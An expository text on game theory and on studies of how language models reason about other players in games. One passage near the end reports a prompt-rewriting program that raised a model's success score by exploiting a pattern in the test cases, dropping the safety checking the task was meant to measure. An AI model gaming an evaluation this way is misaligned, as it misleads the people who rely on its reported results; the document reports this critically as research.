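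*Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that the usual result can reverse when the agreement itself is risky, so that caution improves a player's terms. If a deal might leave a player worse off than no deal, a more risk-averse player needs better terms before agreeing. Suppose a joint project gives one partner a 50 per cent chance of losing $10. A risk-neutral partner would require a gain of at least $10 in the other case, but a CARA partner with α = 0.05 would require about $21. Part of the extra money only compensates the partner for a risk it dislikes.

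The effect of risk aversion also depends on the bargaining procedure. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* covers players who take turns making offers and prefer to settle early. In some of its solutions, risk aversion increases a player's payoff. Osborne found that in a simple bargaining model, making one player more risk-averse can leave the opponent worse off, and that a player may want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

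### Can ambiguity aversion strengthen a player?

Ambiguity aversion changes equilibria because players no longer fully trust their predictions of each other. Suppose a player expects certain behaviour but gives a weight δ to the possibility that the other player might do anything. Under the maxmin rule, it values each action at

(1 − δ) × expected payoff + δ × worst payoff.

In the stag hunt, a player who expects its partner to hunt the stag, but with doubt δ, values hunting the stag at 4(1 − δ) and the hare at 3. Hunting the stag together is therefore an equilibrium only if δ is at most 1/4. If δ is higher, both hunt hares and each gets 3 instead of 4.

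In Chicken, the same doubt can help both drivers. A driver with δ = 0.2 is indifferent between yielding and holding when the other yields 62.5 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent. If both drivers have δ = 0.2, each yields 62.5 per cent of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and their average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.34.

Ambiguity aversion can help a driver even when the other driver is not ambiguity-averse. If only the first driver has δ = 0.2, the second must yield 62.5 per cent of the time to keep the first indifferent between yielding and holding, while the first still yields half the time. The first driver then averages about 2.38 and the second still averages 2. But this benefit depends on the drivers reaching the mixed equilibrium. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which the ambiguity-averse driver yields and the other holds, and this is the only equilibrium if δ is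 above 1/2. In it, the ambiguity-averse driver gets 1, as a maximin player would against an opponent committed to holding.

A cautious player benefits more dependably when the opponent's best reply to the cautious action also helps the cautious player. In Hargreaves Heap and Seven's game without randomising, a player known to use maximin gets 8 against an opponent that responds to it, instead of its equilibrium payoff of 5. In Chicken, a known maximin player gets only 1, because the opponent's best reply to yielding is to hold.

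A player's ambiguity aversion may also help another player. Galeazzi and Rich cite work by Greenberg showing that a player can gain by keeping others uncertain about its strategy. Suppose a mediator wants two countries to continue peace talks, which are worth 4 to each. If the talks fail, the mediator will punish one country, which gets 0, and the other will get 9. If both countries know the probability that each will be punished, their expected payoffs from failure add up to 9, so at least one expects 4.5 or more and walks out. But if the mediator reveals nothing and both countries assume the worst, each assumes it would get 0 from failure and keeps talking.

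## How does limited reasoning change the outcome of a game?

In an equilibrium, each player predicts the others correctly and chooses a best response to that prediction. People often fail to do one or both. Models of limited reasoning relax these assumptions in different ways. The same failure can hurt a player in one game and help everyone in another.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

Suppose each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player expects an average of 50, so it guesses 33. A level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33, so it guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which first falls below 1 at level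 10.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this game in groups of 15 to 18. Their first guesses averaged 36.7. Two thirds of that is about 24.5, so a level-2 guess was close to ideal and a guess of 0 would have done badly. Nobody guessed 0, nearly half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond.

The groups then played three more rounds, and by the last one the median guess had fallen to between 3 and 10. But the players did not reason more deeply as they went on, since the most common guess in each round was about two steps below the previous round's average. Nagel attributes the fall mostly to a simple habit. People who had guessed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time, and those who had guessed too low aimed higher. Play can therefore approach an equilibrium even when hardly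 any of the players have worked it out.

A player who guesses 33 may be capable of more than one step of reasoning. Someone able to take a hundred steps would also guess 33 if they expected the others to average 50. Level-k therefore describes players' beliefs about each other as much as their ability to reason.

### Players of different depths

A level-2 player thinks that everyone else is at level 1, which is hard to believe of a large group. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, a player who takes k steps expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who take k steps is

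f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. Each player knows the relative sizes of the groups below its own but ignores the possibility that others think as deeply as it does, or more deeply. With τ = 1.5, the guessing game works out as follows.

| Steps | Share of players | Average they expect | Their guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | None | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
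| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | About 34 | About 23 |

The guesses average 33.5. Camerer and colleagues chose τ to match each group's average guess, which gave about 1.1 for Nagel's players, 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Matching one average with one adjustable number is a weak test. Better evidence comes from 60 other games, where the best-fitting τ had a median of 1.55 and was between about 1 and 2.2 in half of the games.

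Limited reasoning can affect everyone's payoff in a stag hunt, whereas in the guessing game it affects only who wins the fixed prize. Suppose a hunter gets 1 if the whole group hunts the stag, 0.4 for hunting a hare, and nothing for hunting the stag when anyone else does not. In a group of two, a one-step player thinks its partner chooses at random, so it sees a 50 per cent chance of success and hunts the stag. In a group of three, it sees a 25 per cent chance and hunts the hare. Deeper players make the same choices. With τ = 1.5, the model predicts an average payoff of about 0.83 in the group of two and 0.36 in the group of three, although hunting the stag together is an equilibrium in both. In experiments, larger groups are also more likely to end up in the worse equilibrium.

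Players who reason to different depths can also coordinate better. Suppose many firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for 40 per cent of them. If all of them took exactly one step, each would expect half of the others to enter, and all would stay out. In the mixed population, two-step firms predict that the one-step firms will stay out, so they enter. Three-step firms predict that enough others will enter, so they stay out. With τ = 1.5, about 41 per cent enter. Real players also come close to the number the market has room for on their first attempt, though too many enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

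### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

*Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, makes the opposite assumption. Players predict each other's behaviour correctly but don't always choose the best response. Better options are more likely, and serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. The usual version is the logit formula, which is the earlier softmax rule with ε = 1/κ:

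P(a) = exp(EU(a)/ε) / Σ exp(EU(b)/ε).

As ε approaches 0, mistakes disappear. In a game, EU(a) depends on how often the other players make mistakes, so everyone's probabilities have to be consistent with each other.

The *prisoner's dilemma* shows what this can do.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always pays more, so two perfect players get 1 each. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating pays 3q on average and defecting pays 1 + 4q, a difference of 1 + q. When both players follow the logit formula,

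q = 1/(1 + exp((1 + q)/ε)).

With ε = 1, the solution is q ≈ 0.227, so each player cooperates by mistake about 23 per cent of the time. Both average 1.63, which is more than they would get without mistakes, because each gains more from the other's mistakes than it loses from its own. If only one player makes mistakes, it averages 0.73 and its opponent averages 2.08.

*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, describes a related model in which players make mistakes and underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. The cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of it.

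### Cooperation over ten rounds

Suppose the same two players meet for exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't influence the tenth, so both defect in the ninth too. The same argument, called *backward induction*, applies to each earlier round, so both players defect in all ten and each gets 10 in total.

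Players who look less far ahead do much better. If a level-0 player cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game, a level-1 player's best response is to defect only in round 10. A level-2 player's best response to that is to defect from round 9, and each higher level starts defecting one round earlier. Two level-2 players cooperate for eight rounds and defect in the last two, so each gets 8 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 26.

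Two level-k players get 30 − 2k each, so both do worse with each extra step of reasoning they both take. Yet each has a reason to take that step, because a level-3 player gets 28 against a level-2 player, who gets only 23. A player that defects from the start because it wrongly assumes its partner will reason all the way back to the first move gets 14 against a level-2 partner, half of the 28 it could have had.

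In 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that limited memory can make cooperation an equilibrium. His players are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. A machine needs only two states to cooperate until the other defects, but it needs ten to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, because it has to count the rounds. A machine with nine states can first defect no later than round 9. It then earns 24 points from the first eight rounds, 5 from defecting in the ninth and 1 in the tenth. This total of 30 is the same as it would earn by cooperating throughout, so neither player gains by defecting. Neyman also found that near-full cooperation can survive in long games when the machines have many more states than there are rounds, provided that they can randomise and the number of states does not grow too fast with the length of the game.

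Players may be able to cooperate even if only one of them has this limit. If one machine has at most seven states and the other has ten, they can cooperate in equilibrium for nine rounds before the larger machine defects in the last. The larger machine gets 32 and the smaller one 27, both far more than the 10 each would get if both always defected. The larger machine has to know about the limit, because it would want to defect earlier if it suspected that its partner could count to nine. Even then cooperation is not certain, since defecting in every round is still an equilibrium.

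David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that one player's suspicion that the other has limited reasoning can be enough for cooperation, even if neither player is limited. Suppose Bob thinks there is a small chance, d, that Alice plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then copying her partner's last move. Assume the worst case, in which she otherwise always defects. Bob can defect throughout, or cooperate until Alice defects or the last round arrives.

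| Bob's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |
| Start by cooperating | 32 | 9 |

Cooperating gains 18 with probability d and loses 1 otherwise, so it is worthwhile if d is above 1/19, or about 5 per cent. In a game of 100 rounds, about 0.5 per cent is enough. A fully rational Alice then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because once she defects, Bob will know that she is not committed to it and will stop cooperating. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. In a long enough game, they therefore cooperate in most rounds even if both are perfectly rational.

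This argument fails if it is common knowledge that both players are rational, meaning that both know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Then backward induction applies and each player gets 10. Nagel notes that in experiments on finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, play stays far from this equilibrium even with practice, unlike in the guessing game.

### Equilibria that are hard to find

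Players may also fail to reach an equilibrium because they can't compute one. Finding a maximin strategy in a two-player game is easy by comparison. The player looks for probabilities x(a) and a guaranteed payoff v that

maximise v, subject to Σ x(a) · u(a, b) ≥ v for every opposing action b,

where u(a, b) is the player's own payoff and the probabilities add up to 1. This is a *linear programme*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables.

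Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that no fast general method is known for finding Nash equilibria, even with two players. An obvious approach is to guess which actions each player uses with positive probability and then solve for the probabilities, but with 20 actions each, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations to try. It is also NP-hard to determine whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties.

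Finding an equilibrium may not be enough, because the other player may have found a different one, as in the earlier game with two formats. A maximin player does not face this risk, even if it has several maximin strategies.

One alternative is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players and no player gains by committing in advance to ignore it. Simple learning rules find these equilibria in one-shot games. But a game may have many such equilibria, and some include actions that are worse than another available action no matter what the other players do.

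### Caution and mistakes together

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, found an equilibrium that players can compute in any game, provided that they are cautious enough and make enough mistakes. In a *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium*, or RQE, each player is risk-averse about what the others will do. In the simplest version with two players, a player with strategy x, facing an opponent with strategy y, maximises

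min over p of [Σ p(b) · U(x, b) + (1/α) · KL(p, y)] + ε · N(x).

U(x, b) is the average payoff of x when the opponent takes action b, and p is an imagined strategy for the opponent. KL(p, y) = Σ p(b) · ln(p(b)/y(b)) measures how far p is from the opponent's real strategy, y, and N(x) is a term that favours randomising. The player imagines an adversary that chooses p to lower the player's payoff but incurs a penalty for moving p far from y. The minimum over p equals the CARA certainty equivalent of U(x, b) when the opponent follows y.

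This equilibrium includes most of the rules in this area as limiting cases. If α and ε both approach 0, it becomes a Nash equilibrium. If only α approaches 0, it becomes a quantal response equilibrium. If ε approaches 0 and α grows without limit, each player uses its maximin strategy.

Neither ingredient makes the problem tractable by itself. Risk aversion can even destroy helpful structure, since a zero-sum game may stop being one when the players care about risk. With noise alone, the amount needed depends on the game. For one common form of noise, Mazumdar and colleagues proved that two players can find an RQE through simple learning if

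α₁ · ε₁ · α₂ · ε₂ ≥ 1.

The payoffs do not appear in this condition because the proof treats each player's imagined adversary as another player. A player's payoff is its adversary's loss, so the payoffs cancel when we add up everyone's scores, leaving only the terms for risk and noise. It makes sense that caution helps, because a very cautious player's choice depends little on what the opponent does, and in the limit of extreme caution the choice reduces to a linear programme.

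The condition can require a lot of noise. If both players have α = 0.1 per dollar, ε must be at least $10. With this form of noise and ε at $10, a player choosing between two sure payments would take the larger one only 62 per cent of the time if the difference were $10, and 91 per cent of the time if it were $100. The minimum ε is lower for more cautious players.

Mazumdar and colleagues also found settings within this range that reproduced people's average play in 13 simple games to within 1 per cent. This shows that the condition allows humanlike play, but not that the model can predict it. Each game had two players with two actions each, so the model had only two frequencies to match and four adjustable numbers with which to match them.

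Later work extends the idea to games without a fixed end. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives conditions under which the RQE is unique and small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in strategy. Its learning method converges to the RQE if the players also discount the future heavily enough. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) builds another learning method on the same equilibrium.

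### When caution makes players contribute

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two players each get 1 if at least one of them does a job, and any player who does it loses 0.4. The table gives the game's equilibria under the logit formula with ε = 0.2.

| Risk aversion | How often each does the job | Average payoffs |
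|---|---|---|
| None, symmetric | 56% and 56% | 0.58 and 0.58 |
| None, one free-rides | 88% and 20% | 0.55 and 0.83 |
| α = 5 | 73% and 73% | 0.63 and 0.63 |

Without risk aversion, the game has three equilibria, since either player can be the free-rider. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states that this kind of noise produces a unique equilibrium in any finite game, but a small amount of noise does not do so in this example.

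At α = 5 only the symmetric equilibrium remains. Each player does the job 73 per cent of the time but acts as though the other does it only 40 per cent of the time, and so does more itself. Both do better than in the other symmetric equilibrium. The total payoff is higher when one player free-rides, but that arrangement is fragile because two free-riders from different pairs average only 0.27 each if they meet.

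In another example, two robots push an object towards a target 1 unit away, and effort is costly. With ε = 1, each pushes with an average force of 1/(3 − α/2). Risk-neutral robots push with a third of a unit each and leave the object short of the target, because each ignores the benefit to its partner. At α = 1 they push with 0.4 each, which is the best symmetric arrangement. As α approaches 2, they get the object to the target, but the extra effort leaves them worse off than the risk-neutral pair.

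Qu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simple cooking game. In all 30 runs, ordinary training produced a pair in which one agent did most of the work. Agents trained to be risk-averse about their partner both contributed, and did better with partners they had never met. In a chasing game, however, this training slightly reduced agents' performance with their usual partners. When pairs of small language models debated maths problems, the method raised the share of problems that both got right by 2 to 14 percentage points, depending on the pair.

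### Misreading the other player

Limited reasoning does the most harm when players misjudge each other and a clash is costly. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to a harsh version of Chicken. If both drivers hold course, each gets −8. If only one holds course, that driver gets 5 and the one who yields gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver holds course a third of the time.

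| First driver | Second driver | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | Equilibrium strategy | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Tosses a coin | Equilibrium strategy | 0.67 and −0.17 |
| Tosses a coin | Knows this and responds | 3 and 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | Tosses a coin | −0.5 and −0.5 |

A driver who tosses a coin does best against an opponent who knows about it, because that opponent always yields. Knowing also helps the opponent, though it gets much less than the coin-tosser. Liu and colleagues conclude that payoffs are a poor measure of how well a player reasons.

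Deeper reasoning doesn't reliably prevent a crash. Suppose a level-0 driver always yields, and every higher-level driver assumes the other driver is one level below it. A level-1 driver then holds, a level-2 driver yields, and a level-3 driver holds. Two level-1 drivers therefore crash, as do two level-3 drivers, while two level-2 drivers both yield. In each crash, both drivers carry out a threat that they expected to make the other yield.

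Such an error may be hard to correct by watching the other player. A driver that yields could be at level 0 or level 2. A level-0 driver would still yield if it learned that its opponent was about to yield too, but a level-2 driver would hold. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes the same problem in bargaining, where a level-2 player can make the same demand as a level-0 player. An observer can infer a player's depth only from a game in which each depth leads to a different action.

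Threats are also riskier against players who may not think at all. In an ordinary equilibrium, a threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, 22 per cent of players choose at random. If they have two options, half of them, or about 11 per cent of all players, will defy the threat however terrible it is. A player committed to answering defiance with a disaster that lowers its own payoff by 100 therefore loses about 11 on average, even if every opponent who thinks gives way. The 11 per cent comes from the model's assumption of random choice, not from measurement. Camerer and colleagues call that assumption a placeholder, and they chose it partly because it makes the model easier to fit.

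Commitments meant to make a rival back down can fail in the same way. If one firm in the earlier output example commits to producing 6, its rival's best response is 3, and they earn 18 and 9 instead of 16 each. But if each firm expects the other to back down, both produce 6, and at a combined output of 12 neither earns anything. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, let firms choose when to commit as well as how much to produce. With a realistic average number of thinking steps, their model rules out the outcome in which one firm takes the full leader's share and the other backs down. The first mover may still commit to more than the usual output, but to less than a leader would produce against a fully rational rival.

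## How well do language models reason about other players?

A language model's move in a game rarely shows how the model chose it. The model may have predicted what the other player would do, recalled a textbook answer or reacted to a word in the prompt. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in standard games because the solutions appear in many of the texts that models learn from. In some of these games, such as the bargaining game in the previous section, a level-0 player and a level-2 player also make the same move.

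### Games in which each depth has its own move

Zhang and Sarkar designed four games in which each level of reasoning up to at least 9 leads to a different move. In the simplest, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and score that many points, plus a bonus of 24 if their number is exactly 2 below the other player's, or 8 if it is exactly 1 below. A level-0 player ignores the bonus and names 70. A level-1 player names 68, a level-2 player names 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In another game, for five players in a ring, the moves run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, so a model can't find them by extending a simple pattern.

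Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro played these games. In one version, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models chose the move for the right depth of reasoning, as a range across the four models.

| Game | Prompt gives opponent's depth | Model infers it from past moves |
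|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demands on a shared pot | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when the prompt stated the opponent's reasoning depth. It calculated each best response correctly but tended to stop one step early against deeper opponents. When answers one level away from the target were also counted as correct, it scored at least 91 per cent in every game.

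The scores of 1 to 3 per cent partly reflect how the replies were marked. In that game, each player demands between 1 and 20 points. If the demands total more than 20, the lower bidder gets 80 per cent of its demand and the other gets nothing. A level-1 player demands 19, so Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the correct reply. But they added random variation to the past moves, and by their formula a level-1 opponent demands 19 only about 41 per cent of the time and usually demands less. Against that opponent, 18 earns about 5.9 points on average and 15 earns about 10.5. A model that replied sensibly to the moves it saw would have scored zero. The variation had less effect in the numbers game, where the models did well and a level-1 opponent names 68 about 96 per cent of the time.

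A less excusable error was that the models often identified a level-0 opponent's move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far, which suggests that they expect opponents to be strategic. Sonnet 4.6 was right 40 per cent of the time when its reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected it to do, and 19 per cent of the time when it did not. Its reasoning mentioned this in only 6 per cent of cases.

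### Guessing too low, and not adjusting

Models also seem to overestimate people in the game of guessing two thirds of the average. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which capable models guessed around 18, against about 37 for people. Starting from 50, a guess of 18 takes about two and a half steps of reasoning, and 37 takes less than one. The winning number among people is about 25, so the models guess too low, although they still come closer than the average person. A guess of 18 isn't a best response to other models either, because if everyone guessed 18, the winning number would be 12.

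Teo's own study tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. At most temperatures, guesses fell as model size rose to 14 billion, apart from an anomaly at 3 billion. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9 with its parameters stored at 4-bit precision and about 44.5 at 8-bit precision, so a technical setting unrelated to strategy greatly changed its apparent depth of reasoning.

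The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature. If level 0 is a guess of 50, this is less than one step. But 44.4 is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from 100. A single guess can't distinguish these explanations.

Teo also had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and every token it put into a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token it put in, while the other three gained 1.2 between them. When the prompt stated the others' average contribution, the 32-billion-parameter model raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, about as much as people do. The 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its contribution by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens.

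Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by about 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contribution rose slightly at every model size. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it usually contributed its regular amount even when it was told in the prompt that the round was the last. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response for a type of game and don't revise their beliefs as they play. The lack of defection in the last round is good evidence for this, but the steady contributions are weaker evidence because each agent played with similar agents that didn't cut their contributions either, so it had little reason to revise its beliefs.

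### Cooperation across 25 models

Larger models sometimes defect at the end of a game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. The models had similar scores for coordination and depth of reasoning. In the ten cooperation games, which include several prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most often, at 71.5 per cent, while GPT-5 Nano did so only 1.5 per cent of the time.

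The table shows how often some of them cooperated in particular rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | Under 1% |

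Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5 per cent of the time after a defection, and it treated the last round like any other. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not apply backward induction here.

Gemini 3 Pro behaved like the level-1 player in the previous section's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, who cooperates until the last round and then defects. Affonso compares this pattern to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, but a single step of reasoning about a trusting partner would also produce it.

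The nine most capable models, including all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only against scripted opponents and only once per combination. A model that copies its opponent will cooperate more or less often depending on the scripts it meets, so small differences between models in these figures mean little.

Age and size don't explain the spread in cooperation rates. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash, although Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. Teo attributes the lack of last-round defection in Qwen 2.5 to its smaller size. Size may be part of the reason, but Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, didn't defect in the last round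 either.

### The same models defect in one-shot games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Affonso in *CoopEval*. They tested six models in four social dilemmas. In single-round versions, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Both studies include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the difference can't come from the age or size of the models. The length of the game explains it better. A player that expects to meet its partner again has a reason to cooperate, and the same models cooperated much more often when Tewolde and colleagues repeated the games.

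The instructions probably matter as well. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. In Affonso's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32 per cent of the time in the last round of a repeated game, even though there were no later rounds for its choice to affect. A cooperation rate measured under one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to behaviour under another.

### A response to the word "Cooperate"

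The names of the moves can determine the outcome. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When asked for a move without reasoning, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round with copies of themselves, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B almost always defected.

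Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt one piece at a time. Removing the game's name or rescaling its payoffs hardly affected the larger models. Replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" reduced their cooperation to between 36 and 52 per cent. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time.

The small model's defection was just as superficial, as it had apparently recognised a famous game rather than calculated what to do. When the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task, still with the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", its cooperation rose from 2 per cent to an average of 51 per cent.

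Lekeas and Stamatopoulos traced how the choice forms inside Llama-3-8B by reading the activity after each of its 32 layers as though it were the final output. Until about three quarters of the way through, defecting was the more likely choice. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95 per cent near the end, before falling to 39 per cent at the last layer. They could also move this probability smoothly from 0 to about 93 per cent by setting the strength of a single pattern of activity in one layer.

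This is good evidence that the pattern affects the choice in Llama-3-8B, the only model on which the paper reports such interventions. The paper's account of the larger models is less convincing. It argues that the size of the last-layer correction matches how the models behave when they reason step by step. But in its own results, Llama-3-70B ended with the strongest internal leaning towards cooperation, at 82 per cent, and almost always defected when it reasoned step by step.

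The Claude models cooperated even though Affonso's prompts labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F, so they can't have been reacting to the word "cooperate". Affonso suggests that the cooperation comes from how each developer trains its models to behave. That training probably contributes, since Teo found that Qwen models with instruction training opened with higher contributions than those without it. But Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the override exists before such training, so the training seems to adjust a tendency that models pick up from text.

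The override also does not make models cooperate unconditionally. When any of the three larger models played Llama-3-8B, both players ended up defecting. A model that gets 3 points a round with a partner like itself therefore gets about 1 with a partner that defects.

### Paying to protect a partner

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) studied a problem closer to real work. Two agents each choose an option in their own case, where one option is secretly unsafe. An agent can't check its own case. It can find the hazard in its partner's case and post a warning, but only by giving up a reward for doing a task of its own. If warnings are accurate and partners follow them, an agent's payoffs are as follows.

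| | Partner checks | Partner does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Do not check | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The game is a stag hunt in which the reward for trust is very small. Both agents do best if both check, but there is also a much safer equilibrium in which neither checks. Checking has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than 90 per cent likely to check, and a maximin player would never check.

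| Model | How often it checked | Both agents chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 22% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27% | 0% |

Against a partner that checks 27 per cent of the time, not checking yields a payoff of about 0.39 and checking about 0.08, so Fable 5's usual choice not to check was the best response to a copy of itself. Selfishness doesn't seem to be the reason for that choice, though. In another experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner to always check, and varied the model's share of the team's reward. Fable 5 checked in 98 per cent of the cases in which checking reduced its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Its reluctance to check in the original game may instead reflect doubt about its partner, but the two experiments used different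 prompts, so this is only a plausible reading.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite contrast. When its partner was scripted and its private payoff was stated explicitly, its choices matched its own interest almost exactly. In the original game, it still checked 70 per cent of the time when the price of checking rose from 0.10 to 0.30. At that price, an agent maximising only its own payoff would never check, even if it were certain that its partner would check. Sol may have given weight to the team's score, or it may have expected a similar partner to make the same choice. A model that reasons in the second way will do well with copies of itself but badly with partners that reason differently.

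A good joint result also doesn't show that the agents reasoned about each other. Malenfant used a program that rewrites prompts to raise the score. The program raised Muse Spark's success from 22 to 100 per cent but cut its rate of checking from 51 to 0.3 per cent. The new prompts relied on a pattern in the cases, where the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

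### Agreements between models

If models defect when nothing holds them to cooperation, one remedy is to change the game. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record.
- **Mediation:** players may let a third party choose for them, under a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
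- **Contracts:** players may agree to pay each other depending on what they do.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In theory, each arrangement can support full cooperation among purely selfish players, though reputation may require a record that also covers the partner's past partners. In practice the results were very different. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results for a simulated population in which the more successful models became more common.

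| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediation require little guesswork about other players because the terms specify what will happen. Reputation requires a model to judge a stranger by its record and predict how later partners will judge the model itself. The models were poor at this. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, and they did worse when given extra information about past partners.

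Repetition can also support agreements that harm people outside the game. If the two firms in the earlier output example each produce 3 units instead of the equilibrium amount of 4, each earns 18 instead of 16, but buyers pay 2 more per unit. A firm that breaks the agreement by producing 4.5 earns 20.25 in that round. If its rival then returns permanently to the equilibrium output, breaking the agreement is more profitable only if the chance of another round is below about 53 per cent. The 80 per cent chance of another round in *CoopEval* would be more than enough to keep prices high.

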